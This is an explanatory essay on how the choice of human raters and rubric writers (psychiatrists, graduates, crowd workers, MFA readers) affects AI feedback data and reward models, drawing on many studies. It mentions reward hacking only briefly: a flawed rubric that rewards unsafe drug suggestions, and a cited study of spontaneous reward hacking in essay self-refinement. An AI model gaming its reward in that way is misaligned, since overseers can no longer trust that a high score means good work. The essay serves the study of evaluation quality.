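The psychiatrists might have agreed more if they had compared answers instead of scoring them. A lenient rater and a strict one can score the same two answers very differently and still prefer the same answer.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts on Chinese painting to score 150 paintings from 1 to 5 and also to compare them in pairs. The experts' rankings agreed more when based on comparisons than on scores, with a Kendall's W (a measure of agreement from 0 to 1) of 0.795 versus 0.697. Comparisons produced higher agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and artistic quality. The advantage remained when the researchers used equal numbers of judgements from each method, so it didn't come only from collecting more data.

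The objection is a good one, even though judging paintings is quite different from judging advice to a suicidal person. Much of the disagreement on boundaries was about how high to score, and having raters compare answers instead would remove that part. Jafari and colleagues have released their ratings, so anyone can check how similarly the psychiatrists ranked the answers.

Asking experts to choose between two answers can't settle what makes an answer better. If one answer reminds the user that it comes from an AI and the other is warmer, one expert might choose the first and another the second. Comparisons also don't show whether either answer is acceptable. Two psychiatrists may agree on which of two answers is less dangerous when neither is safe to give, so for questions about suicide a developer also needs some judgements of whether an individual answer is safe.

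Three raters are also very few. The study's margins of error for boundaries are narrow, but they probably describe how these three people would rate more answers, not how three others would rate them. A and B had fairly similar averages for boundaries, so much of that result depends on C, whose view might be shared by half of psychiatrists or by hardly any. All three raters had trained in the United States, and their opinions about using AI for mental health support may have influenced their scores as much as their clinical outlooks did. Jafari and colleagues accept that other panels need to repeat the study, and claim only to show that disagreement this large can occur among qualified people.

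### Unclear instructions or different aims

Some disagreement goes away when raters get better information. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context, 13.4% where the question was clear but the medical answer was uncertain, and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. A developer could therefore reduce disagreement by supplying details such as a patient's age or current medicines. The reduction would probably be small, because this difference explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

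Discussions between AI safety researchers give a rough idea of how the causes of disagreement can divide up. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort them.

| Cause of disagreement about safety proposals | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
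| They expected different results, such as how well a technique would work | 23% |
| They gave different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| Other | 19% |

Clearer writing and closer reading could remove the first three causes, which make up 28% of the total. Sharing the earlier work would remove another 9%. Experts with different expectations can keep disagreeing until someone runs the experiment. The 21% that comes from weighing novelty and importance differently is a disagreement about aims, which no experiment can settle.

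One more sentence in the rubric would probably have brought A's and C's scores for boundaries much closer together. The rubric gives 4 to an answer with a "clear role statement" that recommends professional care when needed, and 2 to one that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that has no disclaimer but sensibly suggests seeing a doctor fits neither description. Jafari and colleagues think more training would not have resolved the psychiatrists' disagreement, because each was applying a coherent outlook, but this is only partly right for boundaries.

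But that sentence would have had to say whether a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI, which would mean choosing between A's outlook and C's, whereas telling raters a patient's age favours nobody's outlook. The psychiatrists could then apply the instruction consistently, but their agreement would show that they had followed the developer's policy, not that psychiatry supports it.

### Choosing a side by choosing raters

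A, B and C would all pass a filter for certified psychiatrists. A developer that hired only A would train its model to treat a suggestion of professional help as enough, while one that hired only C would train it to keep reminding people that it is an AI. Neither developer would learn from its own data that the other view existed, and a single rater's consistent scores could make the question look settled.

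A small panel's majority vote can easily differ from the majority view in its profession. Suppose 60% of a profession holds one view and 40% the other. If a developer picks three members at random and takes a majority vote, the minority view will win about 35% of the time. With 25 members, it will still win about 15% of the time. Developers rarely recruit at random, and a panel from one hospital or training programme may be more one-sided than the profession.

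Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their outlook before they start, and keeping ratings from different outlooks separate. Lin and colleagues' results suggest also checking those statements against the ratings, since the two may not match. A developer could then see which outlooks it was choosing between. A crisis line could reasonably hire psychiatrists who share its policy on when to send callers to emergency care. A general chatbot can't distinguish users in danger from those who are just curious, so its developer has to decide how to handle both. A psychiatrist's licence doesn't show which policy that psychiatrist would choose.

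## Whose views a pool of graduates leaves out

People don't need a degree to judge questions of taste, offence or politics, but a credential requirement can still change the result if graduates judge them differently from everyone else. Researchers have tested for such differences mainly by asking large groups of people to rate the same comments, emails or chatbot answers and comparing the ratings by background.

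### What education does to ratings

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset built with raters who matched the US population by sex, age and race. One group rated how offensive Reddit comments were, another rated how polite work emails were, and a third answered reading-comprehension questions. The table compares people with degrees to people whose education ended at high school, after adjusting for age, race and gender.

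| Task | College degree | Graduate degree |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, from 1 to 5 | −0.015 | +0.052 |
| Politeness, from 1 to 5 | −0.145 | −0.135 |
| Reading accuracy, from 0 to 1 | +0.027 | +0.060 |

Both politeness differences were statistically significant, as was the reading advantage of people with graduate degrees. More educated people gave better answers on the reading task, which had an answer key. They also applied a stricter standard when judging politeness, which had no answer key. Only the reading result is a reason to prefer graduates, but a developer that hires them for their reading also gets their view of what counts as polite.

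Having a degree made only a small difference to how polite people rated the emails. People in their early fifties rated the same emails about 0.3 points more polite than people aged 18 to 25 did, which is twice the difference that a degree made.

Even these differences may be less certain than they look. Only 262 people produced the 13,036 offensiveness ratings, at about 50 each, so one unusually sensitive person could contribute 50 high ratings. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) repeated the offensiveness analysis, accounting for each person's tendency to rate high or low. The estimated differences between groups hardly changed, but their margins of error became about three and a half times as wide, and none of the differences, including those for race and age, remained significant. Maurer and colleagues did not repeat the politeness analysis. If its margins widened by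 the same factor, the effect of a college degree would remain significant, but that of a graduate degree would fall just short.

Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, tested whether such differences reach a trained model. They used 3,968 Wikipedia comments, each labeled for personal attacks by at least six people with no more than a high-school education and at least six with more. They trained 20 small language models on each group's labels and another 20 on a mixture, then compared their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a model catches more attacks with fewer false alarms.

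| Whose labels trained the model | Tested on less educated raters' labels | Tested on more educated raters' labels | Tested on mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 0.885 | 0.861 | 0.873 |
| More than high school | 0.839 | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| Mixed | 0.847 | 0.836 | 0.850 |

Models trained on the less educated group's labels did best on every test, even at predicting the more educated group's labels. They caught more attacks than the other models and raised about as many false alarms.

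The comments and the training method were the same for both groups, so the experiment shows that changing who labels the data can change the model. It doesn't prove that people with less education are better at recognising attacks, because the test labels are opinions too. The researchers also compared one trait at a time, so the two groups may have differed in age or first language, both of which made a difference in the same data. In related data, *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) found that native English speakers rated 5.1% more comments as toxic than non-native speakers did.

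Among people with a degree, having a higher one seems to matter little. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found no significant difference in how raters with bachelor's and master's degrees labeled sexist tweets, and the two politeness effects in POPQUORN are almost equal. Requiring doctorates instead of bachelor's degrees may therefore add little to any skew that requiring a bachelor's degree already causes.

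### Politics, safety and other countries

Selecting raters by education also selects for traits that correlate with education. American graduates earn more on average than other Americans and have been more likely to vote Democratic in recent elections.

Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022) that raters' politics can raise or lower their toxicity ratings. According to Maurer and colleagues' summary of the results, more conservative raters rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other people did, but rated posts in African American English as more toxic. These differences would partly cancel in an average over all the posts, which would hide some of the disagreement.

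For chatbots, the best-known safety ratings of this kind are in DICES, a dataset that Lora Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023. One part of it has 36,050 ratings of 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. These came from the 104 people who remained after low-quality raters were removed, almost all of whom rated every conversation. About 100 ratings per conversation show disagreement much more clearly than the usual three to five. Christopher Homan and colleagues later found differences in these ratings between groups defined by race and gender together. But dividing 104 people by race, gender, age and education leaves only a handful in most groups, so the unusual views of one or two people can be mistaken for the opinion of a group.

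*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the widest international collection of human feedback. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. Before starting, they rated how much various qualities in a model mattered to them. They largely agreed about factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, which averaged 86 to 89 out of 100, but disagreed widely about whether a model should fit their values, which averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26. A narrow pool of raters is therefore much less risky for judging fluency than for judging values.

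Participants also chose what to talk about, and their backgrounds influenced their choices somewhat, though every topic attracted a mixture of people. When raters write the prompts as well as judge the answers, excluding people can also exclude some of the questions they would have asked.

A "representative" sample can still contain far too many graduates if researchers don't match it to the population on education. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues matched their British and American samples to census data on age, ethnicity and gender, but not education, and they acknowledge that the full sample "still skews White, Western and educated". Pei and Jurgens also left education out of their matching.

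### How little a trait says about one person

Other researchers argue that demographic traits matter much less than these group differences suggest. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) calculated how much of the variation in ratings comes from raters' recorded traits and how much from the text they rated.

| Judgement | Explained by raters' traits | Explained by the text |
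|---|---|---|
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | 1.4% | 44.0% |
| Offensiveness (POPQUORN) | 2.9% | 29.0% |
| Toxicity (Sap and colleagues) | 4.5% | 56.6% |
| Toxicity (a larger US dataset) | 10.6% | 24.3% |
| US presidential vote in 2012 | 71.9% | Not applicable |

The POPQUORN figures cover gender, age, race, education and similar traits together, so education alone explains less than the table shows. The toxicity figures also include the raters' attitudes. Much of the remaining variation comes from differences between individuals that none of the datasets recorded.

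Groups of raters can differ greatly in how they label even when group membership explains little of the overall variation in labels. In the study of sexist tweets, the odds that a Black rater would label a tweet as sexist were 5.5 times those for a White rater, yet the tweet being rated affected the label far more than any trait of the rater.

The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a group's average describes each of its members. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much group membership adds to what a model can learn from a person's own ratings. They trained a model on 111,780 toxicity ratings from 5,002 people, with a separate component for each person. Adding components for groups defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve the model, and randomly assigned groups worked just as well.

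Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, used a larger language model and five datasets, including POPQUORN and DICES. Giving the model a rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions for people whose other ratings it had already seen. But most of the gain came from people whose combination of traits was unique, which suggests that the model was using the traits to identify individuals. The traits barely helped with people it had not seen before. Identifying individual raters worked much better than using their traits.

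Hu and Collier's method adds up the effects of separate traits, so the percentages in the table don't capture patterns like the one in Sap's data, where the same people rate some posts higher and others lower. The language model in *Beyond Demographics* could have learned such patterns, but it learned almost none that carried over to new people.

A better reason for caution is that background and attitudes together predicted the presidential vote very well. People may divide over a chatbot's answer about abortion or immigration more as they do over an election than as they do over an email. Most of this research is about rude or hateful language, so it may understate how much a pool's make-up matters for political answers.

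### How a weak effect can reverse a majority

Individuals can be hard to predict from their education even when a pool of graduates gives the wrong picture of the public. The following numbers are invented. Suppose 60% of graduates find a chatbot's answer acceptable, compared with 40% of other people, and 35% of the public are graduates. The share of the public that accepts the answer is

0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 40% = 47%

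A majority of the public rejects the answer, but a pool of graduates accepts it by 60% to 40%.

Knowing whether someone has a degree helps only a little in guessing that person's view. Guessing "reject" every time would be right 53% of the time, and using each person's education to guess would be right 60% of the time. Education explains 3.7% of the variation in this example, which is within the range Hu and Collier found for traits in real data. The two bodies of research are therefore compatible. When a developer combines many ratings, individual differences mostly cancel out, but a difference between groups remains.

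Hiring more graduates makes the result look more reliable without bringing it closer to the public's view, just as extra labels reinforce any error that raters share. A random panel of five graduates would accept the answer 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 graduates would accept it 98% of the time. A panel of 101 random members of the public would accept it only 27% of the time.

The same thing can happen when raters choose between two answers. If 47% of the public but 60% of graduates prefer answer A to answer B, a reward model that matched the public's preferences would score A 0.12 below B under the Bradley–Terry formula. One trained on graduates' choices would score A 0.41 above B, and the language model would learn to write more answers like A.

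Most majorities are safer than this one. The size of the distortion is the gap between graduates and other people multiplied by the share of the public without degrees:

distortion = 20 points × 0.65 = 13 points

With a gap that large, an all-graduate pool reverses the result only if between 37% and 50% of the public accepts the answer. If the gap were 5 points, the distortion would be about 3 points, and the pool would reverse the result only when the public was almost evenly divided. A developer that wants to know public opinion, or wants a panel with the kind of authority Coyne describes, therefore faces the most risk on close, politically divided questions.

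### Which opinions reach the model

The best-known evidence that training on human feedback changes a model's opinions comes from the 2023 paper *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave language models about 1,500 questions from American opinion polls and compared their answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Models without feedback training were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people.

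The researchers pointed out that this resembled the make-up of OpenAI's contractors, most of whom had degrees. The contractors may have shaped the models' new opinions, but those opinions could also have come from OpenAI, which wrote the contractors' instructions and selected people partly for agreeing with its researchers, or from other parts of the training. Comparing finished models can't separate these causes. The models are also several generations old.

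*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) suggests that some of the lean towards educated people in newer models arises before any feedback. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini had 23 openly available models rate texts for politeness, offensiveness and intimacy. They compared each model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with how each group of people had voted. The models included 11 pairs, each with one model trained only to predict text and another also trained to follow instructions.

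Across the three tasks, every model, including those without instruction training, matched college-educated people better than people with a high-school education. Raters can't have directly caused this difference in the models without instruction training, though they could have influenced it indirectly, since recent web text contains some writing by earlier chatbots. A likelier cause is that educated people write a disproportionate share of web text. The models also matched people with college degrees better than people with graduate degrees, so the match doesn't simply improve with education.

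Instruction training did change some of the other leanings. The models were closer to White raters than to Black raters, but the average gap fell from 0.089 before the training to 0.047 after it, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Models without instruction training were generally closest to the oldest raters, while most of those with it were closest to the youngest. Instruction training can therefore move a model towards or away from a group, but the comparison doesn't show whether the people who supplied the training data caused these changes. Some of the group figures also come from the same 250 or so people who rated offensiveness for POPQUORN, so those people's individual habits may have affected the figures.

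Studies of reward models suggest that bias can also come from sources other than the raters. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. The models tended to become more left-leaning, although no one had asked the raters for political opinions. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured words about achievement and independence, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about warmth and belonging. The difference remained when both were trained on the same preference data with the same method.

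Other recent evidence is mixed on whether models favour particular groups at all. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models with people who had labelled offensive content. In one test, the models were consistently least like men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most like women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. In another, which used a different dataset to describe the models' behaviour, the closest groups varied by model.

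*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found no reliable differences between groups in how often a model disagreed with individual raters. Across three datasets, none of the 21 comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. Disagreement rates ranged from 25% to 39% in one dataset, but some groups had supplied as few as 30 ratings, and chance alone can produce differences of that size.

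Training otherwise identical models on graduates' ratings and on other people's would show how much the choice of raters affects a model. The Wikipedia experiment did nearly this with models that detect personal attacks. It is good evidence that rater selection can change a model, but not that it caused the shift in OpenAI's models.

### An open crowd is unrepresentative too

Removing the degree requirement would not give a developer a cross-section of the public. *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020) recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk, and 66.5% of them had a college degree, at a time when fewer than four in ten American adults had a bachelor's degree. About 63% of the recruits were men, 46% were Democrats and 21% were Republicans. Just over half were 34 or younger, an age group that makes up about three in ten American adults. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), an Icelandic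 project that labeled blog comments, 65% of the 170 annotators had a degree.

In the invented example, a crowd that was 66.5% graduates would accept the answer by 53% to 47%. Like a pool of graduates, it would reverse the public's majority, but by a smaller margin.

A few active people can unbalance a crowd further. The Icelandic annotators supplied 114 ratings each on average, but the median was only 27.5, so a minority supplied most of the ratings. Location matters as well. Kirk and colleagues found that people on the recruitment site Prolific were concentrated in Europe and North America, so the researchers had to set up 33 separate national studies with quotas to spread PRISM's participants more evenly. Everyone still had to know English. Pay probably also affects who takes part, since PRISM's £9 an hour is worth more to some people than to others.

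With an open crowd, a developer can partly correct the imbalance by weighting the votes. In the example, counting each graduate's vote as 0.53 of a vote and everyone else's as 1.94 would restore the public figure of 47%. However, 400 people weighted this way give only about as precise an estimate as 277 people in a balanced sample. Weighting cannot correct a pool that contains only graduates, because there are no other votes to count more heavily.

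Weighting assumes that people without degrees who join a crowd resemble those who don't join, which may be false. Maurer and colleagues randomly divided the raters in another dataset into two halves with similar traits, and only about half of the patterns they found appeared in both. Two pools that each match the public on a few traits may therefore still rate differently.

A developer might instead ask a model to answer as a member of the missing group. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this and found that it often backfired in instruction-trained models. Telling these models to rate as a Black person made their ratings less like those of Black raters, mainly because the models exaggerated how offensive Black people found the comments. Telling them to rate as someone with a high-school education brought their ratings slightly closer to that group's on average. But much of the effect of such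 prompts came from a general shift in ratings up or down, regardless of what the named group thought. A developer would therefore still need ratings from real members of the group to know whether the prompt had helped.

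## Expert-written answers and grading rubrics

Developers also pay specialists to write example answers for a model to imitate, test questions with answer keys, and rubrics, which list the criteria for a good answer and the points for each. Raters who choose between two answers only have to recognise quality, but specialists who write answers have to produce it, and those who write rubrics have to describe it in words that will fit answers nobody has written yet.

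Some people can choose the better of two answers but can't write a good answer or a grading rubric. A careful layperson comparing two answers about ibuprofen and blood pressure may well choose the one that warns of an interaction, because the warning tells them what to look up. The same person might never think of the interaction when writing an answer from scratch. This is a reason to expect subject knowledge to matter more for writing than for rating.

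Experts who recognise good work may still explain poorly what makes it good. In Lin and colleagues' study of business ideas, experts' stated criteria usually made a model worse at imitating their scores, and adding their explanations of particular scores didn't solve the problem. Ratings can convey judgement that experts are unable to explain in a rubric.

### How one bad criterion spreads

To grade answers with a rubric, a developer usually has another model check each answer against every criterion and add up the points. Training can then use the total as the reward. Suppose a physician writes this rubric for the ibuprofen question:

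| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 4 |
| Warns that it can weaken some blood-pressure drugs | 3 |
| Advises asking a pharmacist first | 2 |
| Names another painkiller to take instead | 3 |

The last criterion is too loose. The physician was thinking of paracetamol, but an answer also gets the 3 points for naming naproxen, even though it is the same type of drug as ibuprofen and can also raise blood pressure. An answer that gives both warnings, mentions the pharmacist and suggests naproxen scores 12, while the same answer without naproxen scores 9. Training on these scores teaches the model to suggest a replacement, but not which replacements are safe.

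The rubric also deducts no points for a wrong dose, so an answer that recommends ten times the normal dose of paracetamol gets full marks. *RubricArmor* (2026), which presents a method for improving model-written rubrics, illustrates the same two faults: a loose criterion that lets a wrong answer pass, and a missing criterion that leaves an error unchecked.

A rater who overlooks the problem with naproxen gets one comparison wrong, and the next rater may know better, but if the physician overlooks it when writing the rubric, every answer that suggests naproxen gets 3 points too many. If the physician repeats the mistake in 100 rubrics about painkillers, and the model writes 64 answers to each question during training, one person's oversight could distort up to 6,400 scores, all in the same direction.

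Good criteria affect just as many answers, which makes high pay easier to justify. If an attorney charges $400 an hour and spends three hours on a rubric used to grade 1,000 answers, the rubric costs $1.20 per answer. At that price, a developer can also afford a second specialist to check it for mistakes.

### What physicians' rubrics miss

Professionals now write rubrics on a large scale. *PRBench* (2025) contains more than 19,000 criteria for over 1,100 expert-written tasks in finance and law. *ProfBench* (2025) covers 80 tasks in four fields, which it names by credential: chemistry PhD, physics PhD, finance MBA and consulting MBA. It reports that such professionals are hard to recruit.

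One way to test a rubric is to plant an error in an answer and see whether the score falls. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Rubrics Fail* with three medical tests, including HealthBench. They had one model answer the questions and another insert a single error into each answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, checked a sample of 117 pairs of answers. In about 80% of reviews, they judged that the error could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

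On all three tests, the two answers most often got the same score. Panels of clinicians wrote the rubrics for two of the tests, HealthBench and HealthBench Professional. With ties counted as half a win, the original answer won 59.9% of comparisons under HealthBench's rubrics, compared with 50% by chance. HealthBench Professional's rubrics did little better than chance. They average about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in HealthBench, so they were less likely to include the fact that the error changed.

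Lack of medical knowledge doesn't explain this well. The reviewers all agreed that wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds could affect treatment, yet the rubrics were especially bad at catching these errors. Farrow and colleagues point out that a rubric author can anticipate some mistakes, such as telling someone with chest pain to wait, but can't list every wrong number a model might produce. A doctor would probably recognise a hundredfold overdose at once when reading the finished answer, but would have no particular reason to mention it in a rubric written beforehand.

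Rubrics worked better when they named specific facts. In a separate experiment with 490 pairs of correct and incorrect answers, the researchers removed the criteria that checked medical facts from a set of detailed rubrics, and ties on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. A model had written those rubrics with access to information about the correct answers, so a rubric author needs the facts but not necessarily a medical degree.

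Without such information, models have tended to write vaguer rubrics than people do. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that human-written rubrics for individual questions helped AI judges tell good answers from bad ones, while model-written rubrics were typically generic. In an experiment cited by the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), crudely generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at picking the better answer from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may write and apply rubrics much better. Experts' rubrics are often precise but can leave things out, according to *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026).

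Rewording the criteria probably wouldn't make physicians agree much more about whether an answer meets them. Borgohain and Mariathas found slightly more disagreement about HealthBench criteria that called for a value judgement than about factual ones. But the type of criterion, together with the length of the criteria and answers, explained only 1.2% of the variation in disagreement.

Fact-checking can catch some of what rubrics miss. Farrow and colleagues had a model search for evidence on each claim in 380 pairs of answers with tied scores. The model flagged the planted error in about 78% of pairs, but also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Some of the flagged claims in the originals may have been real mistakes, and a developer would need someone with medical knowledge to find out which.

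These studies support using subject knowledge to write technical rubrics, but they don't show how much a credential adds, because none included rubrics written by laypeople for the same questions. The argument for credentials is partly indirect, since rubrics work because they include specific facts, and GPQA showed that skilled people from other fields often can't find such facts even with a web search.

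### Errors in expert-written questions

An answer key spreads its author's mistakes, as a rubric does. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions for testing AI models. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They competed for a share of $500,000 in prizes.

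Despite these credentials, many of the answers seem to be wrong. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, checked the chemistry and biology questions against published literature and concluded that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's creators, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), give lower estimates in *Humanity's Last Exam*, where experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count, so part of the gap comes from how strictly each team defined an error.

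The way the organisers collected the questions probably contributed. Reviewers had about five minutes per question and didn't have to check each answer fully. The organisers also wanted questions that the best models would get wrong, and a question with a wrong answer key easily passes that test because a correct answer is marked as an error.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at Alibaba, later rechecked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs only fixed notation or the explanation that came with the answer, so the 73% of questions that were repaired or left uncertain did not all have wrong answers.

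The explanations were less reliable than the answers. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check, 36.8% had a wrong answer and 65.9% had a faulty explanation. For biology and medicine, the figures were 38.2% and 66.4%. Experts evidently find it easier to reach a correct answer than to explain it correctly, which is a concern for developers who train models on experts' written reasoning.

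Some of the mistakes look like the work of people who know a subject well. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which a "draft" model proposes words and a "target" model accepts or rejects them. The problem was to find how often the target accepts a proposal if both are the same model. The question's author answered less than 100%, because computer chips introduce tiny rounding differences. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly 100%, which is the theoretical rate. An engineer could defend the original answer as a description of real hardware, but the question wasn't explicitly about hardware.

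Correcting questions or their answers greatly changed models' apparent ability. On the corrected text-only questions, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. The increase may exaggerate the effect of the errors, because the team found suspect questions partly by checking where models' answers differed from the answer key, and models suggested some of the repairs, though human experts made the final decisions.

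Laypeople could hardly have written most of these questions, and the auditors needed experts to find the mistakes. A developer that buys technical questions or rubrics therefore has good reason to ask for writers who know the subject, but should also pay a second specialist to work through each answer independently.

### Trained and untrained readers

Creative writing has no correct answers, so training can change readers' preferences without making them more correct. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 readers with master of fine arts (MFA) training from leading American creative-writing programmes with 516 college-educated general readers. The comparison therefore tests what training in creative writing adds to a college education.

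The readers compared pairs of passages of up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Each pair had one passage by an MFA-trained writer and one by an AI model, and the readers didn't know which was which. In the first stage, the researchers gave the models instructions and a few examples. In the second, they fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on each author's complete works. The table shows how often readers chose the AI's passage. The first-stage figures are calculated from the paper's odds ratios.

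| AI passage | Question | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From instructions | Closer to the author's style? | 29% | 51% |
| From instructions | Better written? | 27% | 57% |
| After fine-tuning | Closer to the author's style? | 74% | 80% |
| After fine-tuning | Better written? | 58% | 70% |

In the first stage, the MFA-trained readers and the general readers disagreed about which writing was better. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that matched the MFA-trained readers' choices would score the AI's passages about 1.0 below the human ones, while one that matched the general readers' choices would score them 0.3 above. A developer would therefore train its model towards different prose depending on which group's choices it used.

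The MFA-trained readers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 on writing quality compared with 0.08. They seem to have learned a common standard. Clichés explain a small part of what they disliked. A shared standard makes their ratings easier to learn from, but it doesn't make their taste right for everyone who uses a chatbot. Nobody judged their own work, but the readers came from the same group that wrote the human passages, so they may have favoured their own kind of writing.

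The MFA-trained readers preferred the AI's passages after fine-tuning, so loyalty to human writers can't fully explain their preferences. The novels had in effect served as demonstration data, and the model that learned from them beat graduates of leading writing programmes. This suggests that a developer can judge potential writers by their published work instead of their degrees. It doesn't show that MFA graduates write poor examples in general, because an author's own books are the ideal material for imitating that author.

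A 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found a similar preference for AI writing among people without expertise in poetry. Readers saw poems by writers such as Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot, along with ChatGPT's imitations. They did slightly worse than chance at telling the two apart (Davis, 2024, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*) and found the AI's poems more inspiring, meaningful and moving (University of Virginia, *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?*). The researchers' explanation is that the AI's poems were simpler and may have been easier for non-experts to understand (quoted in PsyPost).

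Davis, a computer scientist, thinks those readers were wrong about the poems' quality, as his title makes clear. The study can't settle whether he is right because it had no group of trained readers. It does show what a model would learn from ordinary readers' choices. Only the MFA experiment shows trained readers choosing differently from others, and it used short prose passages.

### Whose taste to teach

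Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told the economist Tyler Cowen in October 2025 that Mercor could pay poets $150 an hour because a model can use what they teach it to serve billions of users (Conversations with Tyler, *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*). He wanted them to write rubrics like those a professor might use to grade students' poems. Cowen objected that, according to Kant, a rubric can't capture taste. Foody replied that people with taste could choose the better of two poems instead. This would help if poets can recognise a good poem without being able to say why it is good, but the developer would still have to decide which poets to ask.

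Although his company has screened applicants by university, Foody said he would look beyond poets who had "spent a lot of time in school" to people whose writing becomes popular with readers. But choosing poets by popularity favours a particular taste too, probably for poems that are easy to understand, if Porter and Machery are right about why readers liked the AI's poems. That makes sense for a company that wants to please its users, and Foody acknowledged that users' wishes sometimes differ from those of the top 1% of poetry experts.

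He expected AI labs to differ on whether to follow a consensus or a handful of top experts, and said there was "no correct answer". Cowen didn't want to give today's poets so much influence, because he finds some too postmodern or too focused on identity and prefers older poetry. He suggested choosing judges from a field's best period, such as film critics from the 1960s and 1970s. Someone still has to decide which period was best, and Cowen's choice for poetry would exclude nearly everyone a developer could hire.

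Foody guessed that models will eventually learn the tastes of every era and match them to each user. To build such a model, a developer would have to record whose taste each rating or rubric represents. If the developer averaged the choices of MFA-trained and general readers into one score, the model could not learn that the two groups had different tastes.

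## Selecting raters by tested performance

A developer can give applicants some of the work and score it instead of relying on degrees. Work-sample tests predict performance in ordinary jobs better than years of schooling do, and most of the tests developers give raters are variations on them. These variations differ in when raters take them and in what developers compare the answers with.

### Tests before the work starts

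Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, used a work-sample test to find people who could judge machine-written summaries. They started with 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who had good records on the site. Each worker studied definitions and examples of six qualities, such as faithfulness to the original article, explained the task in their own words, and then marked three summaries. Sixty-two failed an attention check. Only 26 matched the researchers' answers with at most one mistake. Those 26 could go on to about an hour of further rating, and 12 finished it.

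The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each person who qualified. GlobalLogic's premium for super raters, about $5 an hour, would add up to that much in nine hours. The test was cheap partly because its first stage paid only about $2 an hour. At GlobalLogic's generalist rate of $16 an hour, it would have cost about $170 per qualified rater, or 34 hours of the premium, which is still a small sum for someone who stays for months.

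On a new task, the qualified workers agreed with one another far more than unscreened workers did, with an alpha of 0.534 against 0.080. It is much less clear that their judgements were correct, because on a sample of 50 their scores had a correlation of 0.03 with experts' scores, with a margin of error from −0.61 to 0.65. The test had found careful people who shared a standard, which may have differed from the experts'.

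A team can also require both a credential and a test. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) hired 23 native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject for *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, a study of how AI models edit essays. All 23 then graded trial essays of known quality, some by professional essayists and some by middle-school pupils. Most attentive adults could tell those apart, so the trial was probably better at detecting carelessness than at measuring fine judgement.

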